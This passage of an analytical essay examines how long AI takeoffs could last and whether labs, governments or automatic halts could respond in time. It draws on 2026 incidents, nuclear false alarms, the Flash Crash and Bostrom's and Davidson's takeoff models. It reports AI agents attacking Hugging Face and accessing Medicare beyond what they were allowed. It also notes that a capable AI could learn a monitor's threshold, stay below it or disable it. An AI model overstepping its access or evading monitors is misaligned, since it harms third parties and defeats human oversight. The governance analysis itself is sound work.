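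Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors, whom OpenAI admitted voluntarily, but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI defends the programme by saying that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI also says the assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord. That may well be true, since the Accord requires less than Altman pledged. But Mowshowitz seems right about the pledge, because the assessors can speak only to approved staff and cannot read internal messages, restrictions that would be unusual for an employee.

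Evaluators also depend on employees willing to speak. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, according to CNBC.

### No checked restraint so far

No public record from October to early December 2026 shows two or more laboratories carrying out a shared limit on training or deployment that outsiders verified. By then, almost 140 days had passed since Hugging Face's disclosure. A secret agreement is conceivable, but other companies could not rely on one they did not know about.

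Some of the arrangements needed for a joint pause already exist. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment that METR ran between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Four rivals can therefore admit the same inspector before an emergency. METR's new assessment at OpenAI covers the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, which is the kind of work a joint pause would have to cover.

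The evaluators have no common rule to check. The laboratories would first have to agree on a limit, such as a maximum size for RL runs. They would also need a way to count computing power that works in every company's data centres, and a penalty for breaking the rule. According to Reuters, companies have discussed with evaluators a measure that would bar those working inside one laboratory from working at another at the same time. This would protect trade secrets, but it would also make a common rule harder to check, because no single evaluator could compare the two laboratories.

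### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists went through all three stages in the 1970s over recombinant DNA techniques, which join genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg unilaterally postponed an experiment that would have put DNA from a tumour virus into a common gut bacterium, after colleagues warned him of the danger. In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two types of experiment, one involving antibiotic resistance and toxins, the other animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

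About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, 216 days after the letter appeared in *Science*. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant holders on 23 June 1976, 698 days after the letter. From then on, committees reviewed experiments, and a laboratory that broke the rules could lose its funding.

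The delay did little harm because the moratorium was in force while scientists worked out the rules. AI laboratories could likewise stop certain training runs first and then negotiate the checks. The biologists, however, had much less to lose. Most worked at universities on public grants, and the field had no products to sell. They competed hard to publish first, but a scientist who waited a year lost only some priority, and no investor lost a fortune. The NIH also had power over most American researchers that no one has over AI companies. Berg argued in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that the scientists could speak freely because they worked in public institutions, and that later controversies would be harder to settle this way.

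Later events support him, because rivalry over a valuable product led to a breach of NIH rules in less than a year. Genentech, which turned recombinant DNA into a business, was founded in April 1976. In early 1977, a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. The team destroyed the clones and repeated the work with approved material.

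AI laboratories are easier to police in one respect, because training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, whereas thousands of biologists could do the restricted experiments on an ordinary bench. But the biological hazards turned out smaller than many had feared, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within three years, which supports critics of an AI pause. A moratorium on AI training could likewise hold back useful work over a danger that never appears, with far greater losses.

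### Why restraint is quick to start and hard to keep

The case for relying on laboratories is that a few chief executives can talk to each other in an afternoon, and each can stop a training run by instructing staff. A minister would need a legal power, an inspector and probably a court to do the same. The statement of 28 July also shows that many senior people at rival companies already agree on the problem. But Clark describes its signatories as coming from the major Western laboratories, and an agreement among them would leave Chinese developers free to continue.

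Competition is the main difficulty. If one laboratory leads another by two months, an 11-day pause leaves it in front, but a three-month pause while the rival keeps working puts it behind. The leader therefore risks little by pausing briefly for repairs, but much more by pausing long enough to solve a hard safety problem. Axios points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them another reason to keep releasing models.

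Anthropic had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the unconditional promise and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The condition makes sense for one company, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But if every laboratory adopts it, the followers never pause, because they have no lead, and the leader pauses only until its lead is nearly gone. In a close race, when the industry would need a pause, two laboratories that are level would both continue, however dangerous their models.

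A different conditional promise, in which each laboratory agrees to stop if the others do, would avoid this. Each company would then need to know whether its rivals had really stopped, so checks matter more for a long pause than for a short one.

Three days after Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's delay of one of its own models. His example is fair, since OpenAI's pauses also needed nobody's agreement, but it does not address dangers that take longer to fix than any company can wait. Meta signed the White House Accord two weeks later, which was consistent with Zuckerberg's position because the Accord sets no pace.

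Competition law is another obstacle. The Sherman Act forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a pact to hold back better models could look like one. Making the pact for safety reasons would not automatically protect it. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineers' ban on competitive bidding and rejected their defence that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The authorities also have reason to be suspicious. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using an agreement on joint pollution research to delay cleaner cars, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

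Narrow safety standards carry less legal risk than a general agreement to slow down. Companies can also ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan. In March 2020 the department and the Federal Trade Commission promised to answer within seven days for projects responding to the pandemic. A government could therefore remove most of the legal doubt about a joint pause in about a week if it wanted one, or leave the question unresolved for months if it did not.

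### Where each kind fits in Bostrom's classes

The figures below measure how long each industry-wide step took from 16 July 2026, when Hugging Face's disclosure made the danger visible to every laboratory. Other events also influenced these steps, so the figures do not prove that the attack caused them.

| Step | Counted from | Days | Takeoff class of the same length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's September pause | Incident of 20 September | 0 | Fast |
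| OpenAI traces the July attack to its agents | Start of the attack | 9 | Fast |
| OpenAI matches Anthropic's pledge | Amodei's essay | 0 | Fast |
| Both pledges on evaluators | Hugging Face's disclosure | 58 | Moderate (months) |
| White House Accord | Hugging Face's disclosure | 75 | Moderate (months) |
| METR starts work inside Anthropic | Hugging Face's disclosure | 91 | Moderate (months) |
| OpenAI announces its four assessors | Hugging Face's disclosure | 123 | Moderate (months) |
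| NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA | Letter of July 1974 | 698 | Moderate (years) |
| Checked restraint among AI laboratories | Hugging Face's disclosure | None after almost 140 | Unknown |

A laboratory could pause on its own during the longer fast takeoffs if somebody noticed in time. Once one company has made a promise, others can match it within a day, but in 2026 the first promise took eight weeks. No precedent in AI shows how long verified restraint would take to arrange. At the biologists' pace, it would take laboratories about two years, which is well within the length of a moderate takeoff. Evaluators who already work in several companies could shorten that time, while commercial rivalry could lengthen it or prevent verified restraint altogether.

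In a takeoff of a few days, the only useful pause is at the laboratory where the takeoff is happening. Its staff would have to recognise the takeoff faster than OpenAI recognised its own agents in July.

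## What people can do within minutes, hours or days

Nuclear commanders and stock exchanges already deal with events that move too fast for people to hold a meeting. In nuclear command, a person makes the final decision in minutes, choosing from plans that others wrote earlier. On an exchange, a computer can stop trading to give people time to think. Bostrom's comparison with the nuclear suitcase draws on nuclear command, but automatic trading halts are at least as relevant to a fast takeoff.

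### A president's few minutes

A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. In that time, officers would have to detect the launch, judge whether it was real and brief the president, who would still need time to send an order. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think this leaves the president less than ten minutes to decide. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former CIA director and defence secretary, in which he gave a range of three to seven minutes.

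Nearly everything except the president's decision to launch is ready beforehand. The suitcase reportedly holds a book of war plans, and the president carries a card with identification codes. No one else has to agree to the order. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* accepts that the procedure in theory leaves enough time for each step, but warns that it puts speed ahead of deliberation.

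The deadline partly depends on earlier choices. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress requested, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) explain that the pressure to decide within minutes comes mainly from land-based missiles, which cannot leave their silos. Submarines at sea would survive an attack, so a president could wait and retaliate later. Chambers and colleagues consider a massive strike on the silos the least likely of the extreme cases they examine. In others, a president might have hours or days.

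A government could gain time by planning to absorb a nuclear attack before retaliating, one of the proposals that the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* discusses. Chambers and colleagues advise keeping the option of a prompt launch because they think it deters attacks. They would instead improve warning systems and train the president's advisers.

### False warnings and Petrov's decision

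On 9 November 1979, computers at three American command posts showed a huge Soviet attack. A test scenario had got into the live warning system, which passed the warning on automatically, as designed. Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and leaders decided not to retaliate, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

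Gates also says a military assistant woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski used some of the few minutes President Carter would have had to respond to wait for confirmation before calling him, and learned just in time that the alarm was false. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates this to 9 November 1979. But PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says that day's alarm came shortly before 9 a.m., so Gates may have been describing an alarm in the early hours of 3 June 1980.

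A faulty computer chip caused the 3 June alarm and another three days later, when some bomber crews started their engines. By the end of June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff had issued new procedures for confirming warnings before moving any forces. Defence secretary Harold Brown told Carter that the automated parts of the system might occasionally mislead people, but nobody would take an "irretrievable" step because of ambiguous computer data (Time).

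Brown's distinction explains much of how the system works. Crews can start engines on weak evidence because they can switch them off again, whereas a launch is final. Even the reversible steps carry some risk, because the other side may see the bombers preparing and take it as a sign of an attack.

The best-known false alarm came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more, to a command centre near Moscow. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, treated the reports as false and did not pass them on as an attack. He reasoned that the United States would begin a war with far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual (Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*). Sunlight reflected off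 clouds had triggered the warning, and a program meant to filter out such errors had failed, according to RFE/RL.

Soviet planners had chosen the sensors, the alarm and the chain of command in advance, which left Petrov to judge whether the warning was real. He may not have prevented a war, because his superiors might also have doubted the report. His judgement depended on a clear idea of what a real attack would look like. An engineer watching for an AI takeoff has no clear idea of what one would look like, and would find it much harder to decide whether to believe an odd reading.

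### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the most detailed official record of a market crash that moved faster than its participants could react. The report, by the staffs of the two American market regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, centres on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index.

| New York time | Event |
| --- | --- |
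| 2:32 p.m. | A large fund starts a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:45:27 | The E-mini falls by more than 5% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computer pauses E-mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and prices steady and begin to recover |
| After 2:45 | Many individual shares keep falling, and some trade for a penny |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back at ordinary prices |

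The fund had set its program to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Fast automated traders then passed contracts back and forth among themselves, which raised the volume, so the program sold more. The sale finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken the fund more than five hours.

The exchange's chairman told the Senate that the price fell 12.75 points in about half a second just before the pause (Duffy (2010)). Many investors leave "stop orders", which tell a broker to sell once the price drops to a chosen level. Each sale can lower the price enough to trigger more stop orders, starting a cascade. The exchange's computer pauses trading when it calculates that such a cascade would push the price outside a preset range. This pause lasted five seconds, which was long enough for buyers to return.

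CME Group, which runs the exchange, pointed out that the futures stopped falling at the pause while the stock market, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but a committee advising the regulators also thought it had worked. The committee warned that five seconds might be too short if important news were driving the fall (FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*).

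The pause worked even though nobody yet understood the crash. The regulators' staffs took 12 days to produce a preliminary report and 147 days for the full one, and people kept arguing about the causes after that. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to the crash by placing orders he meant to cancel.

Other safeguards worked less well. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too sharply, so that staff could assess the risk. This was prudent for each firm, but when many stopped at once, few buyers remained for individual shares. The halt for the whole stock market did not take effect because it required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones index, which fell by about 9%. That evening the exchanges decided to cancel trades at prices more than 60% away from those before the crash, a threshold they had to choose after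 the event because they had no fixed one.

### The circuit breakers that followed

In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission approved a "circuit breaker" for individual shares (CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010)). Regulators later replaced it with moving price limits and lowered the thresholds for halting trading across the whole market.

| Automatic halt | Trigger | Length |
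| --- | --- | --- |
| E-mini pause of May 2010 | A cascade of stop orders would leave the preset range | 5 seconds |
| Single-share breaker of June 2010 | Price moves 10% within five minutes | 5 minutes |
| Current market-wide breaker, first two levels | S&P 500 falls 7%, then 13% | 15 minutes each |
| Current market-wide breaker, third level | S&P 500 falls 20% | Rest of the day |

The market-wide circuit breaker halted trading four times in March 2020. The MWCB Working Group, an industry group that reviewed the halts, concluded that they had calmed the market without doing harm.

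Other halts have gone wrong. Within days of the single-stock circuit breaker's introduction, a mistaken trade triggered a halt in Washington Post Company shares. The later price limits are better partly because they block trades at absurd prices before they happen.

China's experience was worse. In January 2016 its exchanges introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5% fall and an end to the day's trading after 7%. Prices hit both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the trading day lasted less than half an hour. Regulators suspended the scheme that evening. One common explanation is that the limits made investors rush to sell before a halt could trap them, which made a halt more likely.

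### When people have days

A few days can be enough for real deliberation. President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba on 16 October 1962 and announced a naval blockade six days later. His advisers spent that time arguing over alternatives, and several who had favoured an air strike changed their minds. His brother Robert, who took part, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

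Kennedy and his advisers had six days to deliberate about the missiles in Cuba because a spy plane had photographed them before they were all ready, and because the discovery remained secret. Kennedy also already had a navy to carry out the blockade. Bostrom is therefore right that people in a fast takeoff would depend on existing means. But his phrase "scant opportunity" to deliberate fits a takeoff of minutes or hours better than one that takes five or six days and is noticed on the first day.

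### How long it took to notice the AI incidents of 2026

That last condition is demanding. The table gives the dates for three sets of incidents in 2026.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Attack public on 16 July, OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| Access to Australia's Medicare, the public health insurance scheme | 18 June | August | Government learns on 10 September |
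| Anthropic's test breaches | Some in April | By 30 July | 30 July |

The Australian government learned of the Medicare access 84 days after it happened, and OpenAI had known for at least ten of those days. Anthropic's earliest breaches became public after three to four months. The last row gives only an upper limit on the time taken to notice, since a company can discover a breach well before disclosing it.

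Hugging Face was much quicker than OpenAI. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. That would put the detection at about the start of the attack. Its staff could see the damage but not who was responsible.

OpenAI had warning signs before the attack. It reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff investigated and advised that the test could continue. After a second alert on 5 July, they shut down the affected service and made repairs. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

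Counting from the alert on 27 June, there were 14 days to respond before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI connected its agents with the attack 23 days after the alert and blocked the test the same day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model involved, and on 29 July it shut down another version from the same family. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

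The evidence for the alerts of 27 June and 5 July is OpenAI's own account. The company asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

Because of these delays, a rule that depends on people noticing a takeoff can fail in moderate takeoffs as well as fast ones. Suppose a government relies on a laboratory's staff to notice a takeoff and report it. If that took as long as the news from Medicare, a three-month takeoff would be almost over before the government heard, and in a year-long takeoff the government would lose nearly a quarter of the time.

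But the three incidents are a poor sample for estimating how long people would need to notice a takeoff. They were limited in scale, and some happened in tests where developers had deliberately switched off safeguards. A system improving fast enough to reach superintelligence might produce much more obvious signs, such as a jump in test scores. Incidents that staff stop within minutes also seldom make the news, so the reported ones make noticing look slower than it usually is. On the other hand, nobody can count the incidents that went unnoticed, and a more capable system might be better at hiding.

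Monitoring has also improved. OpenAI says the automatic review system in its public products would have flagged many of the dangerous actions the agents took in July, so part of the problem was that OpenAI had not used existing tools in its research. It has since extended its monitoring, and it began its September pause on the day of the incident.

### Automatic halts and false alarms

Laboratories could remove most of the delay by having a computer stop the work as soon as a measurement crosses a limit. Yudkowsky's "controlled ascent" of 2001 was an early version of this idea in AI safety. OpenAI's threshold for slowing Astra was less automatic, because people had to decide whether the model had crossed it.

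The difficulty is that real emergencies are rare, so even a good monitor will mostly raise false alarms. Let $p$ be the chance of a real emergency on a given day, $d$ the chance that the monitor detects it, and $f$ the chance of an alarm on an ordinary day. When the alarm sounds, the chance that the emergency is real is

$$P = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a real emergency happens once in 1,000 days, and the monitor catches 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm on 1% of ordinary days. Then $P$ is only about 9%, or roughly ten false alarms for each correct one. If the laboratory waits for a second, equally good monitor to agree, $P$ rises to about 91%, and the pair still catches 98% of emergencies.

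Checking one monitor against another works only if they fail independently. In 1979 three command posts showed the same attack because they were all displaying the same mistaken data, so their agreement was not evidence that the attack was real. The satellites were an independent source. An AI model that monitors another model with similar training may miss the same errors.

How sure people should be before they halt depends on the cost of each mistake. If an unnecessary halt costs $C$ and a missed emergency costs $L$, halting is worthwhile when

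$$P > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

If missing an emergency is 1,000 times as bad as pausing training needlessly, a 0.1% chance of an emergency is enough to justify a pause, so the laboratory should stop even on the 9% alarm. But launching a nuclear weapon by mistake could be as disastrous as failing to respond to a real attack, so $P$ has to exceed about 50% to justify a launch. This is a good reason to let a computer pause a market or a training run but not launch a missile.

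The formula treats every false alarm as equally minor, which may not remain true. After ten needless halts, engineers under pressure to finish a model might raise the threshold or start overriding the alarm. Leaving the decision to staff avoids needless halts, but they can dismiss a real warning, as happened on 27 June.

Halts are also easier in markets for three reasons. First, an exchange controls all trading in its contract, whereas a halt at one AI laboratory leaves the others running. Second, traders cannot switch off the exchange's computer, but a sufficiently capable AI system might learn where the threshold is and stay below it, or disable the monitor. Third, a paused market can recover as buyers return, while a paused AI system has the same flaws when it restarts. OpenAI's stop on 5 July lasted two days, and the repairs made in that time failed. A halt rule for AI therefore needs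 a condition for restarting, such as an outside check of the repairs, which may take weeks even if the halt took a second.

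## Other ways to draw the boundaries

Two takeoffs of equal length can leave people very different amounts of time when they most need it. If each lasts eighteen months, the system might improve at a steady pace in one. In the other, a numerical example from Bostrom, it improves tenfold over fifteen and a half months and then a hundredfold in the last two and a half. Bostrom's scheme classes both as moderate, although a government that first became alarmed in month fifteen would be in far more trouble in the second.

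### A thousandfold gain in eighteen months

The example is in a box in *The kinetics of an intelligence explosion*, the chapter of *Superintelligence* that sets out the three classes. It uses Bostrom's growth formula, which divides design effort (optimization power) by the difficulty of improving the system (recalcitrance).

At first, people supply nearly all the effort, at a constant rate $c$, and the system's capability $I$ doubles every 18 months. Bostrom chose this pace because it roughly matched what Moore's law and better software had delivered together. Constant effort can sustain it only if the system gets easier to improve as it gets better, so recalcitrance has to fall as $1/I$:

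$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{c}{1/I} = cI, \qquad c = \frac{\ln 2}{18}\ \text{per month}$$

Later the system also works on itself. Bostrom sets its contribution equal to its capability, so the total effort becomes $c + I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = I(c+I)$$

The crossover comes when $I = c$, because the system then contributes as much as the people do. If the clock starts there, the system becomes $n$ times as capable after

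$$t = 18\log_2\frac{2n}{n+1}$$

months.

| Capability relative to the crossover | Months since the crossover | Time taken by the latest tenfold gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 times | 7.5 | |
| 10 times | 15.5 | 15.5 months |
| 100 times | 17.7 | 2.2 months |
| 1,000 times | 17.97 | 1 week |
| 10,000 times | 17.997 | 17 hours |

The book gives 17.9 months for the thousandfold gain, slightly less than the formula does. At 18 months the formula gives infinite capability, but Bostrom notes that a real system would start to run into physical limits by then, if not sooner.

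The takeoff begins at the human baseline, before this clock starts. If the system had to become four times as capable between the baseline and the crossover, and did so at the original pace, that would add 36 months. The takeoff would then last four and a half years, but the step from a hundredfold to a thousandfold gain would still take a week.

How sharply the curve bends depends on the assumption about recalcitrance. Bostrom also works out a case in which recalcitrance is constant and the system supplies all the effort. Growth is then exponential, so every tenfold gain takes the same amount of time. With a doubling time of 18 months, a tenfold gain would take about five years and a thousandfold gain about fifteen years, which falls between "years" and "decades".

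There is some reason to doubt the version with falling recalcitrance. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the research group Forethought, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse point out that researchers in virtually every field have needed more and more effort to sustain the same rate of progress. If that was also true of computing, the 18-month doublings came from growing effort, and recalcitrance did not fall as fast as Bostrom's example requires. Bostrom offered the example as an illustration. It shows that a takeoff's total duration can conceal a very short final stretch, but not that a real takeoff would have one.

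### Economic output, automation and milestones

Some definitions depend on the shape of the growth curve as well as the length of the takeoff. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He thought output was a good indicator of AI's other large effects, including military ones. To double in four years, output must grow by about 19% a year. At 3% a year, the world economy takes more than 23 years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be very fast by historical standards.

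*A slow takeoff might still look fast* calculates how fast AI output could grow in a slow takeoff, assuming that AI can replace people perfectly and that total output is AI output plus human output. Suppose AI output triples every year. Four years before it equals human output, it is just over 1% of human output. Over those four years, AI growth nearly doubles total output, and ordinary growth in human output completes the doubling. In the next year, AI output grows from 100% to 300% of human output, and the total doubles again. Christiano's line between slow and fast takeoff is therefore at roughly a threefold increase in AI output per year. Below that rate the takeoff is slow, although AI could still go from negligible to dominant in about five years.

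An economic test makes sense if the concern is how much warning people would get. If output has doubled in four years before the fastest change begins, people will have lived through an obvious upheaval. But the test can miss a takeoff inside a laboratory whose systems are not yet on sale.

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them, with tasks weighted by their economic value in 2020. The measure is based on what AI could do, whether or not anybody has deployed it. This lets him model takeoff from quantities such as investment, computing power and software efficiency. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, the median result is 3.6 years if AI reaches full automation before 2100.

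Davidson's interval ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, since an AI that can do all cognitive tasks has reached the human baseline. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a review of his work, reports his estimate that significantly superhuman AI would follow within a year of full automation. It compares such progress to skiing down Mount Everest, a descent that is continuous but not gentle.

Davidson's 3.6 years and Bostrom's "months or years" measure different periods, but the difference is easy to miss. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review by the research organisation RAND, describes Davidson's takeoff as the time from human-level to substantially superhuman AI, which is close to Bostrom's definition but not to Davidson's own. (Language models drafted most of the review, and RAND's researchers checked and revised it.)

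Gan took the 18 months in his model of a pause from the AI Futures Project's scenario, which measures takeoff as the time between two milestones. The second milestone is AI that surpasses human experts in every field, which is well short of strong superintelligence.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord measured takeoff from near-human AI to AI that far exceeds people in almost all areas, much as Bostrom did, but they classed a takeoff of months as fast. A slow takeoff would allow more safety research, but they also wanted to know how many parties would end up with advanced AI. In a takeoff of years, a developer would probably license its system to others, and competitors would have time to catch up. They were unsure whether this would be better overall, but thought it would at least keep the balance of power closer to the present one and make the outcome depend less on any single system.

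They also allow another endpoint, a world in which AI does almost all economically productive work. That could come much later than AI becoming able to do the work. The RAND review cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this gap comes from the wording of the questions, since different descriptions of the same achievement can shift answers by ten to fifteen years. Even so, takeoff could take decades longer when measured by deployment rather than capability.

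### One scenario under each definition

In an imaginary scenario loosely modelled on Davidson's figures, AI can do 20% of cognitive work in January 2030 and all of it in January 2033. By October 2033, the best system has reached strong superintelligence.

Christiano's test also depends on an assumption about when companies sell their systems. Suppose they sell every system as soon as it works, and world output doubles between the start of 2030 and the end of 2033, then doubles again during 2034. If the leading laboratory instead keeps its systems to itself until October 2033, output grows by 3% a year until then and doubles over the following twelve months.

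| Definition | Period that counts | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bostrom | January to October 2033 | Moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | January to October 2033 | Fast |
| Christiano, with immediate sales | 2030 to 2034 | Slow |
| Christiano, with systems held back | October 2033 to October 2034 | Fast |
| Davidson | January 2030 to January 2033 | Three years |

The two Christiano rows have opposite answers, although the AI is equally capable in both cases on every date, because the secretive laboratory changes what outsiders can see and use. This difference matters to a government that relies on economic statistics to notice a takeoff, but much less to one that has inspectors in the laboratory.

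Nobody can apply any of these definitions until the takeoff is over or nearly over. In February 2033, no one in the scenario knows whether the rest of the takeoff will take nine months or nine years. The RAND review suggests that governments should decide beforehand which observations would make them reassess their plans, such as an AI system completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or AI having substantially automated more than half of AI research. Officials can't use these triggers to predict how long a takeoff will last, but they can check them while there is still time to change their plans. Checking the second would require data that laboratories mostly keep private.

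### Whether a takeoff could last only days

Bostrom gives several ways a system could improve very abruptly. In one, an AI has one part that uses specialised techniques for particular problems and another that reasons generally. As long as the general part finds worse solutions than the specialised one, improving the general part adds nothing to the system's performance. Once it finds better ones, the whole system improves as fast as that part does. Anyone who tracked only the results would see no improvement and then a rapid rise. Alternatively, researchers might be missing one key insight, and the first system to use it could jump from below human level to far above it.

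In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky assumed that once an AI's self-improvement passed a critical point, it would reach superintelligence in "weeks or less". He also argued that people exaggerate the distance between a "village idiot" and Einstein because they seldom compare either with a mouse. On a scale that includes mice, the two are close together, so an AI that had taken decades to reach the village idiot's level might pass Einstein's about a month later.

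The main objection is that experiments take time, however intelligent the system is. Hendrik Luuk, who makes this objection in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, tried to measure how much intelligence would still help. He simulated an agent that looks for useful discoveries by trying one hypothesis after another. With probability $\beta$, which stands for intelligence, it picks the best available hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random, and a share $r$ of the available hypotheses are useful. Its chance of choosing a useful one is

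$$\pi(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)r$$

When one hypothesis in ten is useful, the chances are 19% for an ordinary agent with $\beta = 0.1$ and 91% for a superintelligent one with $\beta = 0.9$. The superintelligent agent is therefore about 4.8 times as fast. If half the hypotheses are useful, it is only 1.7 times as fast, because guessing works nearly as well. Its advantage cannot exceed $0.9/0.1$, or nine times, however rare useful hypotheses become.

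Luuk then ran the simulation with tests that took either 1 or 100 units of time. Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units to make every available discovery with the slow tests and 9.4 with the quick ones, which is about nine tests' worth of time in each case. The agent would need about nine weeks if each test were a week-long laboratory experiment, but only about a working day if each test took an hour.

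The simulation's assumptions determine much of its conclusion. Its agent tries one hypothesis at a time and must run a full test for each. A real system might run a thousand experiments in parallel, design one that settles several questions, or find the answer in old data. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect all of this. They argue that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to planning them well. They accept that experiments would still slow progress, especially those that must be done in sequence, such as drug trials on people.

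Luuk's argument also covers a later stage than Bostrom's takeoff. He starts with a superintelligent agent that already exists and asks how quickly it could acquire the knowledge and control to reshape the world. If he is right, a system might still reach superintelligence in a week but then need months to do anything drastic with it. Governments would then have time to respond well after the takeoff had ended.

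Reaching superintelligence also requires experiments, though of a different kind. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that AI researchers often wait days for a result. If an improved model depends on ten experiments in a row and each takes three days, the improvement takes a month, however fast the AI works between them. A takeoff lasting days would require much faster experiments or very large gains from a few of them.

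In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2016) responds to critics who held that an AI could learn only as fast as it could interact with the world, arguing that static material can also provide feedback. Chess players improve most by studying grandmasters' games, guessing each move and then checking what the grandmaster played. The Go program AlphaGo learned from records of human games and from games against itself. An AI could test its predictions of human behaviour against the vast number of conversations recorded online. Some fields, such as physics, would probably need new experiments, but an AI could start with those that do not, such as mathematics and software security.

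Sotala also doubts that human intelligence is near a natural limit. The size of the birth canal and the brain's energy needs limit how large a human brain can be, and neither has anything to do with how useful more intelligence would be. He concludes that AI could plausibly become a major or even dominant actor within days or weeks.

He found no firm lower limit on the time required, which shows that nobody has ruled out a takeoff of days but doesn't show that one is likely. His argument about recorded material is also open to the objection Katja Grace raised against Bostrom's reading machine, that such a system would already have read most of the internet.

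Sotala and Luuk disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Luuk accepts that trial and error can be very fast in purely digital work, and Sotala accepts that it can't be in some physical sciences. They disagree about whether a system could gain decisive power through digital means alone, for example by breaking into computers and persuading people. If it could, the slowness of physical experiments would give little protection.

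### Where current views fall

The RAND review sorts current views into three positions. In the "gradual" view, AI speeds up AI research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, and the path from human-level to substantially superhuman AI takes years. In the "rapid" view, automated research compresses years of progress into months or weeks. In the "persistent bottleneck" view, a shortage of hardware, data or ideas could delay superintelligence until a decade or more after AI fully automates research. The review adds that even *AI 2027*, a scenario known for its early dates, may be consistent with the gradual view.

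| View | Length | Bostrom's class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky in 2008 | Weeks or less | Fast, or between fast and moderate |
| Sotala | Days or weeks possible | Fast, or between fast and moderate |
| RAND's rapid position | Months or weeks | Moderate, or between fast and moderate |
| Davidson, after full automation | Up to a year | Moderate |
| AI Futures Project | 18 months | Moderate |
| RAND's gradual position | Years | Moderate |
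| RAND's bottleneck position | A decade or more | Slow, or between moderate and slow |

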